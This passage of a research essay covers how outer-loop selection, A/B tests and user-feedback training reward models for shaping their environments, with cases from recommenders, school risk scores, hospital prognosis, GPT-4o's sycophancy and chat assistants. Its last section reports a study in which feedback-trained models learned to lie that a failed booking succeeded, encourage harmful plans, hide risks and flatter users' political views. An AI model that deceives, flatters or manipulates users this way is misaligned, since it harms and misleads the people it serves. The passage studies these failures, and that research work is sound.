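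Gradient descent misses this gain for two reasons. The gain appears only when the prediction passes a cutoff, so a small change from 0 has no effect on it. The gain also comes one step later, when the software treats the new numbers as given, so smoothing the cutoff would not help. Training follows only the gradient for accuracy on the second number, which pulls the prediction back towards 0. In the experiments, models trained by gradient descent alone almost never exploited the gain.

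### Copying the best performers

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, a method from Jaderberg and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It trains many models in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and repeats these steps:

1. Train every model by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, the interval.
2. Measure each model's performance. In this test, the measure is the loss on the last step of the interval.
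3. Replace the worst 20% of the models with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters and their settings, such as the learning rate.
4. Randomly change the settings of all the models slightly, then resume training.

The third step compares whole models by their results instead of using a gradient, so it can favour a model on the far side of the cutoff if one exists. Random targets make the predictions fluctuate, which produces some of these models. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second prediction is above 0.5 on about 7% of steps, although gradient descent pulls it back each time.

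Suppose one model has been predicting 0.6 and another 0. On a single step, the first model has the lower loss about 65% of the time. The advantage is modest, but selection applies it repeatedly and copies the winner's parameters.

Larger populations and shorter intervals made the models exploit the gain more often. If one model in a hundred is above the cutoff, a population of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a population of 1,000 almost certainly does. With shorter intervals, selection acts more often and gradient descent has less time to reverse the effect. At a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step lowers a prediction of 0.6 to 0.588 on average, but ten steps lower it to 0.49, which is below the cutoff.

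### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test removes the cutoff and keeps the delay. At each step, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½.

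Krueger and colleagues wanted the learner to maximise only the current reward, which means defecting. They trained it with REINFORCE and counted only the reward from the current step. The score-function gradient therefore leaves out the later reward and always favours defection, and learners trained this way defected. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

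The learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step and used only that step's reward, although it is easier to see why selection over several steps would favour cooperation. An example adapted from the paper shows how. Suppose five learners receive no gradient training, and selection replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best after each step. All five cooperate and earn 0. One then switches to defecting and earns ½, so selection copies it over a cooperator. The copy also earns ½ on its first step, because the learner it replaced had cooperated. From then on, both defectors earn −½ while the other three learners earn 0, so selection replaces the defectors with cooperators, one after the other.

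A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is probably receiving the benefit now. Selection can therefore favour cooperation through this correlation, without measuring rewards over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to distinguish between the two explanations.

In the first, they used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to produce cooperation, even without population-based training.

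The second control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which usually takes the action with the higher average reward so far. The learner again counted only the current reward, and it explored at random 10% of the time. Defection would have averaged 0 and cooperation −½ if the learner's previous actions had been an even mix, but it mostly repeats its previous action. An occasional defection among cooperative actions earns ½ and raises the average for defection. Once that average exceeds cooperation's, the learner defects several times in a row, earns −½ for each repeat, and soon returns to cooperating.

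In three of the five runs that the paper shows in detail, the learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated, and this behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had set the previous action to cooperation and given the learner one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −½. Without such a start, every learner settled on defection. The control shows that correlation alone can produce cooperation, but not that ordinary Q-learning is likely to do so.

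### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner revisits a copy before the next selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator still loses ½, but the next learner to enter that copy gets the extra 1. Cooperation therefore helps a competitor, and selection favours defection again. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training in both tests and prevented the Q-learning runs from becoming mostly cooperative. It worked less well with 10 learners and selection after every step, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

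### The simulated news site

The third experiment models a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step, the following happens:

1. The simulation draws a reader, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. A small neural network picks an article type for the top position.
3. The reader clicks on an article, with a higher probability for types that interest them. The network learns by gradient descent to predict these clicks.
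4. The reader type's loyalty rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in that article type rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales all its interests to a fixed overall size, so other interests shrink.

The probability of drawing a type of reader is proportional to the exponential of its loyalty, so early advantages grow. A type with the maximum interest of 1 in what it sees gains one unit of loyalty in about 33 visits, and then appears 2.7 times as often relative to the others. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader.

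Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, in 20 trials with matched random seeds. Every 10 steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders without changing their settings. This improved accuracy and sped up learning. It also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and made the interests change more overall.

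A more accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, which in this simulation strengthens those interests. Some of the extra drift could therefore be a side effect of accuracy, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop caused more drift than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it, in both interests and the mix of readers. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the shift. But accuracy also rises as readers become more predictable, so this comparison does not fully separate cause from effect.

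Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift when combined with population-based training. All 20 copies of the site began with the same readers, but different recommenders changed them in different ways, so the best recommendation in one copy could become a poor one in another. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly slowed learning.

### Scoring recommenders as if readers had not changed

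Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and got a worse result for context swapping. Swapping reduced drift early on because it slowed learning. Later, the variety of environments made the recommenders more accurate, and readers' interests ended up drifting further than without swapping. Farquhar et al. also point out that a recommender returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

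Their alternative keeps the recommenders in place and changes the score that the outer loop uses. They tried three versions:

- Calculate the score with readers' original interests.
- Simulate how interests would have changed under random recommendations, and use those.
- Assume that each reader's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step, whatever the recommender does.

A recommender then gains no selection advantage by changing readers' interests. All three versions slowed the drift in interests, the second slightly more than the others. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15% longer. Readers' loyalty changed as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues intended this because they regard winning loyalty through good service as legitimate.

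This is better evidence than the comparison at equal accuracy that selection rewarded the drift, because only the credit for changed interests disappeared, while the recommenders, the gradient training and the copying stayed the same. Drift continued, however, and even completely random recommendations caused some, since readers in this simulation always become more interested in what they see.

Other simulations found that reinforcement learning can reward such changes without an outer loop. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard Q-learning recommender learned to shift simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared recommenders trained with and without a penalty for such shifts. The unpenalised recommender scored higher when judged by users' final preferences, which it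 had helped to shape (7.49 against 5.28), but lower when judged by their initial preferences (−0.08 against 6.21).

In all these studies, the designers decided in advance that recommendations would change preferences. A designer can change the training method and keep everything else fixed, so the simulations can show how different methods respond to such changes. They don't measure how quickly real readers' interests change, or whether the effect is large enough to affect which recommender is selected when recommenders also differ in other ways. Krueger and colleagues' results also held only when the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

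### Outer loops with real users

Companies do select recommenders by their effects on real people. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system at YouTube that combines these tests with gradient training. They write the two levels as

θ*(Φ) = the weights θ with the lowest proxy loss under configuration Φ

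Φ* = the configuration Φ with the highest M(θ*(Φ))

The proxy loss is a differentiable measure calculated from recorded data. Φ includes the network's design, the optimiser and the definition of the reward. M stands for the company's long-term metrics, which the company can measure only by showing recommendations to viewers. Language models propose changes to Φ, test most of them on recorded data, and send the most promising ones to live A/B tests. They then use the results to make their next proposals.

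In one case, the system adjusted four settings of the reward using only live results, and in two weeks it found a combination that raised the main site-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for the video page by 0.21%. Engineers had tried for several months without improving both. The outer loop therefore found gains that training on the proxy loss had missed. The metrics would rise whether the new settings found better videos or made viewers easier to satisfy, so they can't show which happened. Engineers still review the results, and limits on other metrics rule out some changes. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar industrial loop with automatic vetoes and human review.

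A/B tests resemble population-based training without context swapping, because each version keeps its own users for the whole test. A version that changes its users' habits therefore gets the benefit itself. But the versions often share training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test that promoted recent content in some countries. Among the countries without the promotion, users engaged more with the promoted items where past viewing had overlapped more with that of the countries with the promotion. Data from one version had apparently improved the other's recommendations.

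Brennan and colleagues regard this sharing as an error to remove, for example by training each version only on its own users' data. They want a test to include the feedback between an algorithm and its own users, since that feedback will also exist after launch. Context swapping has the opposite purpose, because it passes the effects of a learner's influence on its environment to competitors so that selection will not reward that influence. A more accurate A/B test can therefore reward influence over users more strongly.

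### How long a test lasts

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, which typically last between three days and three months. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign after the test ends. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

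Most of the exceptions involve the quality of content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |
| Facebook removed quality signals, including one for clickbait, from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

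A loop that selected on the early results would have made the wrong choice in all three cases. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, short intervals made selection more likely to find the delayed gain, because the gain arrived after one step. The delayed effects on these platforms took months to appear, so a short test missed them. The examples also show that rewarding delayed effects can be beneficial, since the longer test favoured better content in each case.

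Even a long test can mislead if it ignores users who leave. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) note in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* that a change may look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet reduce total value because it drives users away.

### Choosing which chatbot to release

Companies also use A/B tests to decide which version of a language model to release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in the A/B test had seemed to like the new version, and most automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because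 of the positive signals from users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a New York Times investigation, adds that this version won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often.

OpenAI traced the flattery to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on user feedback. The A/B test helped the model reach the public, but the model already flattered users before the test. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

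The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares this process to evolution because only updates that keep users coming back survive. It acknowledges that the pressure is weak, since each decision to accept or reject an update provides only one bit of information. By that measure, a developer that releases five updates a year applies far less pressure than YouTube's automated system, which runs on the order of 100 experiments a week. YouTube's earlier manual process ran at most about 10 a week.

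## Risk scores with cutoffs in schools and hospitals

Schools and hospitals often use a cutoff to decide when to act on a risk score, like the official who funds projects with reports above 0.6. Their models usually learn from past records, so training does not account for the help or treatment that a new score will trigger. The effects of these decisions are also harder to measure than those of an online recommender, which a platform can test on millions of users within weeks. A school waits years to learn whether a pupil graduates, and a hospital that stops treating a patient never learns what further treatment would have done.

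### Wisconsin's dropout scores

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated it with nearly a decade of the department's data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

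The system scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) on more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent year groups with known graduation results. The system then used the score p and an error margin e, which was about 0.03 for most pupils, to assign a label:

- high risk if p + e is below 0.785
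- low risk if p − e is above 0.785
- moderate risk otherwise

A pupil with a score of 0.75 was therefore high risk, and one with 0.76 was moderate risk. The department chose 0.785 to balance the number of pupils in each group. About 11% of pupils got the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes how schools received a list twice a year with a green, yellow or red mark beside each pupil's name. The main users were high-school counsellors, who had to decide which new ninth-graders to help first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it, and gave schools no firm rules about what help to offer. Nobody systematically recorded what help pupils got. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year.

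The labels ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. But the scores were too pessimistic, especially for White pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A school that helped pupils in order from the lowest score up would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils with the same risk.

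Training rewarded the models only for matching past results. At least three of the five year groups behind the 2020–21 model had received scores, but training treated their results as fixed numbers. If a model were instead judged on its accuracy after deployment, overstating the risk of borderline pupils could reduce its error. Suppose the high-risk label raises the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, and a pupil would have an 80% chance without it. An accurate score of 0.80 doesn't trigger the label and has an expected squared error of 0.16. A score of 0.75 triggers the label, which raises the pupil's chance to 84.8% and lowers the expected error to 0.139.

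### Comparing pupils on either side of the cutoff

The 4.8-point figure is the study's estimate of the label's effect. Comparing all high-risk pupils with all moderate-risk pupils would not isolate this effect, because the groups differ in many other ways. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Pupils with p + e of 0.784 and 0.786 are almost alike, but only those at 0.784 get the high-risk label.

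They kept pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, in districts that looked at the scores, and fitted

graduation = α + τ·H + β(u − t)·H + γ(u − t)

where u is p + e, t is 0.785, and H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 otherwise. This draws a separate straight line on each side of the cutoff, and τ is the gap between the lines where they meet it. If nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, τ is the effect of the label. They estimated the effect of moving from low to moderate risk in the same way:

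| Change of label | Pupils | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, and excluding it would require about twice as many pupils if the estimate stayed the same. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cutoff, and it measures the effect of a label, not of tutoring or any other specific help.

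Later summaries are less careful and err in opposite directions. Perdomo's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Performative Prediction*, reports "no evidence" that the scores improved graduation rates and concludes that the scores are not performative. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites the same study as showing that graduation jumps at the cutoff, with pupils below it much more likely to graduate than pupils above it. Taken literally, that is backwards, because the high-risk pupils below the cutoff graduated far less often than the low-risk pupils above it. The estimated jump at the cutoff does favour pupils just below it, but the true jump could be zero.

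Randomised trials of similar systems are no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

They also question whether schools need individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on features of the school and district, then tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11% of pupils with the lowest scores from the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the second. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils per grade. If help raised the chance of graduating by five percentage points for anyone not already almost certain to graduate, helping the lowest-scoring 11% under either model would lead to roughly 360 more graduates a year.

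The argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which the study could not test directly. The school-based list also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools and districts is a more practical way to raise graduation rates. One reason is that schools can then use remedies such as smaller classes, which they could not assign using individual scores.

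### A harmful model that looks accurate

The Wisconsin label was meant to get help to the pupils most at risk, so that the prediction would turn out wrong. Some medical scores instead help make their forecasts come true, because doctors withhold a burdensome or scarce treatment from patients with a poor forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a policy can harm patients while the scores appear to predict outcomes better. The paper relies on theorems and a numerical experiment and uses no patient data.

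In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with a good chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these are the patients who needed radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

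To put numbers on this, suppose the two tumour types are equally common and survival is as follows:

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

The model is trained on data from a time when everyone got radiotherapy, so it forecasts 0.6 and 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, the hospital treats only the slow-growing tumours, and overall survival falls from 50% to 40%.

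Hospitals often check such models with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the untreated patients now die more often, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

A policy that improves outcomes can lower a model's AUC. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and half have a 20% risk, and a drug lowers the 40% risk to 25%. If the clinic treats patients with a forecast above 30%, the share of patients who have heart attacks falls from 30% to 22.5%, but the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54. If the clinic then dropped the model because its AUC had fallen, it would lose the benefit.

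Van Amsterdam and colleagues used a numerical experiment to test whether harmful cases need extreme conditions. They varied the share of patients with a risk factor, the strength of that factor and the effect of treatment, keeping the values within ordinary medical ranges. Some policies caused harm while the AUC rose, even when treatment helped both groups about equally, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. This shows that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. The theory also covers only a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past in which doctors treated either everyone or no one.

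Checking calibration, which means comparing forecasts with actual rates, would reveal that something had changed. In the radiotherapy example, forecast survival for fast-growing tumours is 40% and actual survival is now 20%. But the drug also breaks calibration, since the forecast risk is 40% and the actual risk is 25%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only where it had no effect. Poor calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that the model may have changed outcomes, but it does not show whether patients are better off.

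Retraining restores calibration but does not repair the harm. The new radiotherapy model forecasts a 0.2 chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 20% of those patients survive. The forecast is therefore performatively stable. It also has the lowest expected squared error when its effect on treatment is counted. Its error for these patients is 0.16, while any forecast high enough to get them treated has an error of at least 0.25. In this case, training that included this effect would also favour the harmful policy.

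### When a poor prognosis ends treatment

After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors use brain scans, reflexes and blood tests to judge whether they could recover. If the outlook is poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can then learn from a mistaken prognosis, because the patient dies whether the prognosis was right or wrong.

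A model trained on such deaths can make the problem worse. Suppose 10 in every 100 patients with a certain test result would recover with continued care, but doctors withdraw care from 80 of the 100, chosen without regard to who would recover. Only 2 recover, so the model forecasts a 2% chance of recovery. If hospitals then withdraw care whenever the forecast is below 5%, no patient with that test result recovers, and the next model forecasts 0%.

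Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many recoveries are lost in this way. They reviewed 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre, of whom 1,431 had died after doctors withdrew life support or after organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts studied each of these deaths, and each estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

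| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | All experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% of cases |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The first figure, 63.8%, is the share of patients for whom at least one expert estimated a 1% or greater chance of recovery, not the share who would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They were judging doctors' decisions, and no trained model was involved.

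Outcomes are better evidence when life support continues. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. It excluded anyone whose life support ended in the first four weeks. A year later, about a third had a good outcome.

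Single tests in the first week were sometimes wrong. Among patients who later did well, 5 of the 29 tested lacked key eye reflexes, and 2 of 19 had a highly abnormal brain-wave recording. Sixteen patients had at least two bad results by day 14, and all of them had a poor outcome. With so few cases, the true rate of good outcomes in this group could be as high as about one in five, but studies in South Korea and Italy also found no good outcomes when two tests predicted a poor one.

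The German patients who did lose life support early had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued care. This suggests that few of them would have recovered, although the treating doctors knew the results and could have acted on them later. Timing is still a concern, since doctors at the US centre who withdrew life support because of expected brain damage did so after a median of 76 hours, when a single bad result is less reliable than in the second week.

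Developers can also keep these decisions out of the training data. *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* trained a model only on patients who survived, to predict whether their brain function recovered well or poorly. The model cannot learn to repeat mistaken withdrawals, but it also learns nothing from the patients who died.

### Retraining across a cutoff

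In the cancer and coma examples, retraining settles on a self-confirming forecast. Retraining may never settle when a forecast leads to treatment that makes the predicted outcome less likely. The heart-attack model first forecasts a risk of 40%, so the clinic gives the drug and the risk falls to 25%. A model retrained on those patients forecasts 25%, which is below the 30% cutoff, so the clinic stops giving the drug. The risk returns to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

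The 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction has a simpler version, which Farina and Perdomo also use. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This would happen at a school that helps every pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is at most 0.5, if pupils graduate if and only if they get help. A forecast of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, and a forecast of 1 leads to an outcome of 0, so full retraining alternates between the two forever. No forecast in between is stable either, because the outcome is always 0 or 1.

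Small gradient steps work better because they keep the forecast near 0.5. If each step moves the forecast a tenth of the way to the latest outcome, a forecast that starts at 0.30 goes to 0.37, 0.43, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.49, and eventually alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53. Even smaller steps keep it closer to 0.5. With the official's cutoff at 0.6, by contrast, training on either side moved the report away from the cutoff.

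Including the school's response in the gradient would not change these steps, because the outcome is constant on each side of the cutoff. Randomly varying the forecasts would not reveal a boundary term either, because the squared error at the cutoff is 0.25 on both sides. The gradient omits nothing about the loss here, even though raising the forecast from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the outcome from every pupil graduating to none.

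### Stability by mixing models

Farina and Perdomo showed that stability is still possible if the school draws its model at random from a collection. Their theorem concerns no-regret learners, whose regret per round shrinks to zero or below over time. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight for the same data.

The proof uses a strong property of these learners. Their guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each new model and then picks the data to make it look bad. People who react to a model also produce data after seeing it, so the guarantee covers them however they react, abruptly or smoothly. If the learner produces T models and the school uses each with equal probability, then on average

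loss of the mixture ≤ lowest loss of any single model on the same data + regret/T

The mixture is therefore almost stable. No single model would have done noticeably better on the data that results from using the mixture, so the school has no reason to retrain.

Retraining on only the latest outcome does not qualify, because its forecasts are wrong by 1 every time, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had a squared error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. Retraining on all the outcomes so far qualifies. Starting from 0, it forecasts 0, 1, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.57 and so on, and its average squared error approaches 0.25. Gradient descent also qualifies if the loss is convex and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

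Randomising avoids a difficulty that arises even when people respond smoothly to the model. As the bank example showed, retraining is certain to converge only when those responses are weak enough. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that, beyond this limit, finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete, even with a well-behaved loss. This means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Such problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

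For squared error and forecasts between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the remaining gap by (1 + ln T)/T. This is 0.056 after 100 models but 0.31 after 11, the number Wisconsin would have trained at one a year while its system ran. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25, so the bound would have guaranteed little there. The theorem also assumes that each model's outcome is known before the next model is chosen, but Wisconsin had to wait years for graduation results.

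Stability also has no direct connection with what happens to pupils. In the example, different ways of forecasting have these results:

| Forecast | Pupils who graduate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | All | 1 |
| Always 0.50 | All | 0.25 |
| Always 0.51 | None | 0.26 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | Half | 1 |
| Stable mixture from retraining on all outcomes | Half | Approaches 0.25 |

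A forecast of 0 is as wrong as possible, but it gets every pupil help. The stable mixture is far more accurate, but half the pupils miss help that would have worked. The radiotherapy forecast of 0.2 is stable without any mixing, and patients die because of it. Farina and Perdomo note that in some worst cases a stable model has the highest possible loss once its own effects are counted, and they leave open when stable models are also optimal. Even an optimal model would only minimize prediction error, which is a different goal from helping pupils graduate or patients survive.

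### Forecasts with and without the intervention

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that forecast the outcome under each treatment, or the difference between those outcomes. For the cancer patients, such a model would forecast 60% survival with or without radiotherapy if the tumour is slow-growing, and 40% with radiotherapy or 20% without if it is fast-growing. The hospital could then see that radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing tumours, and weigh the 20-point gain in survival against the side effects.

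These forecasts also remain correct when the decision changes. The heart patients' risk is 25% with the drug and 40% without it, whichever the clinic chooses, so retraining doesn't make the forecasts alternate. But as with the adviser's reports on two actions, nobody can check the forecast for the option the clinic didn't choose.

The data is hard to get because the records must show who received which treatment, and similar people must have received different ones. The cancer hospital had treated everyone, so its records contain nothing about survival without radiotherapy. Where doctors chose whom to treat, they may have treated the sickest patients first, and the analysis has to account for how they chose or the treatment will look worse than it is. Wisconsin did not systematically record what help pupils received, so its data can at best show the effect of the label a pupil was given.

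A strict cutoff makes this harder. Once a clinic gives a drug to everyone above 30% risk and to no one below, it stops collecting evidence about untreated high-risk patients. Comparing people on either side of the cutoff, as in Wisconsin, measures the effect only near it. Assigning help at random to some pupils further away would measure the effect there too, but it requires many pupils. If about 80% of pupils graduate, measuring the effect of tutoring to within 2.5 percentage points takes roughly 2,000 pupils with tutoring and 2,000 without. A separate estimate for each type of pupil would need that many of each type.

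Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether an existing score helps patients. In such a trial, some doctors see the score, others do not, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. This measures the score's whole effect, including how doctors respond to it, even if its forecasts are inaccurate. Comparing results before and after a hospital adopts a score is easier but less reliable, because other things may have changed at the same time.

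A trial that withdrew life support from coma patients at random would be unethical. But the outcome of withdrawal is already known, so only the outcome of continued care needs to be forecast. The best data for that forecast come from hospitals that keep treating patients for weeks despite bad test results.

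## Chat assistants trained on what users decide

Wisconsin's dropout models learned from past records, so training could not credit a score with the help it triggered. A chat assistant also starts by learning from existing records. It learns to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good replies to sample requests. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score may depend on whether a user gives a thumbs-up, accepts a suggestion or buys something. Training then favours replies that lead to those decisions, whether by being useful or by influencing the user in some other way.

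### One question and two replies

Suppose a shop's assistant answers customers who ask whether to replace a slow laptop. It can give a frank reply, that more memory would fix the old one cheaply, or a pushy reply, that a sale on new laptops ends tonight. Customers buy a laptop 10% of the time after the frank reply and 30% of the time after the pushy one, so the pushy reply changes the decision of one customer in five. The assistant sends the pushy reply with probability p = sigmoid(s), where training adjusts s and p starts at 0.1.

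If the assistant imitates recorded conversations in which sales staff were pushy 10% of the time, the average training step on s is proportional to 0.1 − p, which is zero at the start, so nothing changes. The step does not depend on what the customers did next.

With reinforcement learning, a purchase earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The score-function gradient multiplies each reward by the rate at which s changes the log-probability of the reply sent. That rate is 1 − p for the pushy reply and −p for the frank one:

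| Reply | How often sent | Followed by a purchase | Effect of a purchase on s | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 10% | 30% | +0.9 | +0.027 |
| Frank | 90% | 10% | −0.1 | −0.009 |

The total is +0.018, so training makes the pushy reply more common. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on roughly 13,000 conversations raises its share from 10% to 90%.

The software needs only a record of which reply it sent and whether a purchase followed, so it never differentiates through the customer. The average slope is 0.2 × p(1 − p), where 0.2 is the difference between the two purchase rates. A randomised trial of the replies would estimate the same difference, because the assistant picks its replies at random, and an assistant that learns this way is in effect constantly running small experiments on its users.

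If the pushy reply started out rare enough, an ordinary training run would probably never sample it, as with reports above the official's cutoff. But a real assistant can choose among a vast number of replies, many of them only slightly pushier than its usual ones, so training can often reach the pushy reply gradually.

### Simulated users who give bad feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this kind of training does to a model that starts out well behaved. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the especially good and bad ones with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the model to make the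 thumbs-up kind more likely and the thumbs-down kind less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

There were four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To lie that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
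| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who goes ahead and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the first version, every simulated user gave feedback of this kind. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme during training. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the model's replies, and the starting model almost never behaved badly in most settings. They suggest that training amplified subtle differences among acceptable replies. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in the same way.

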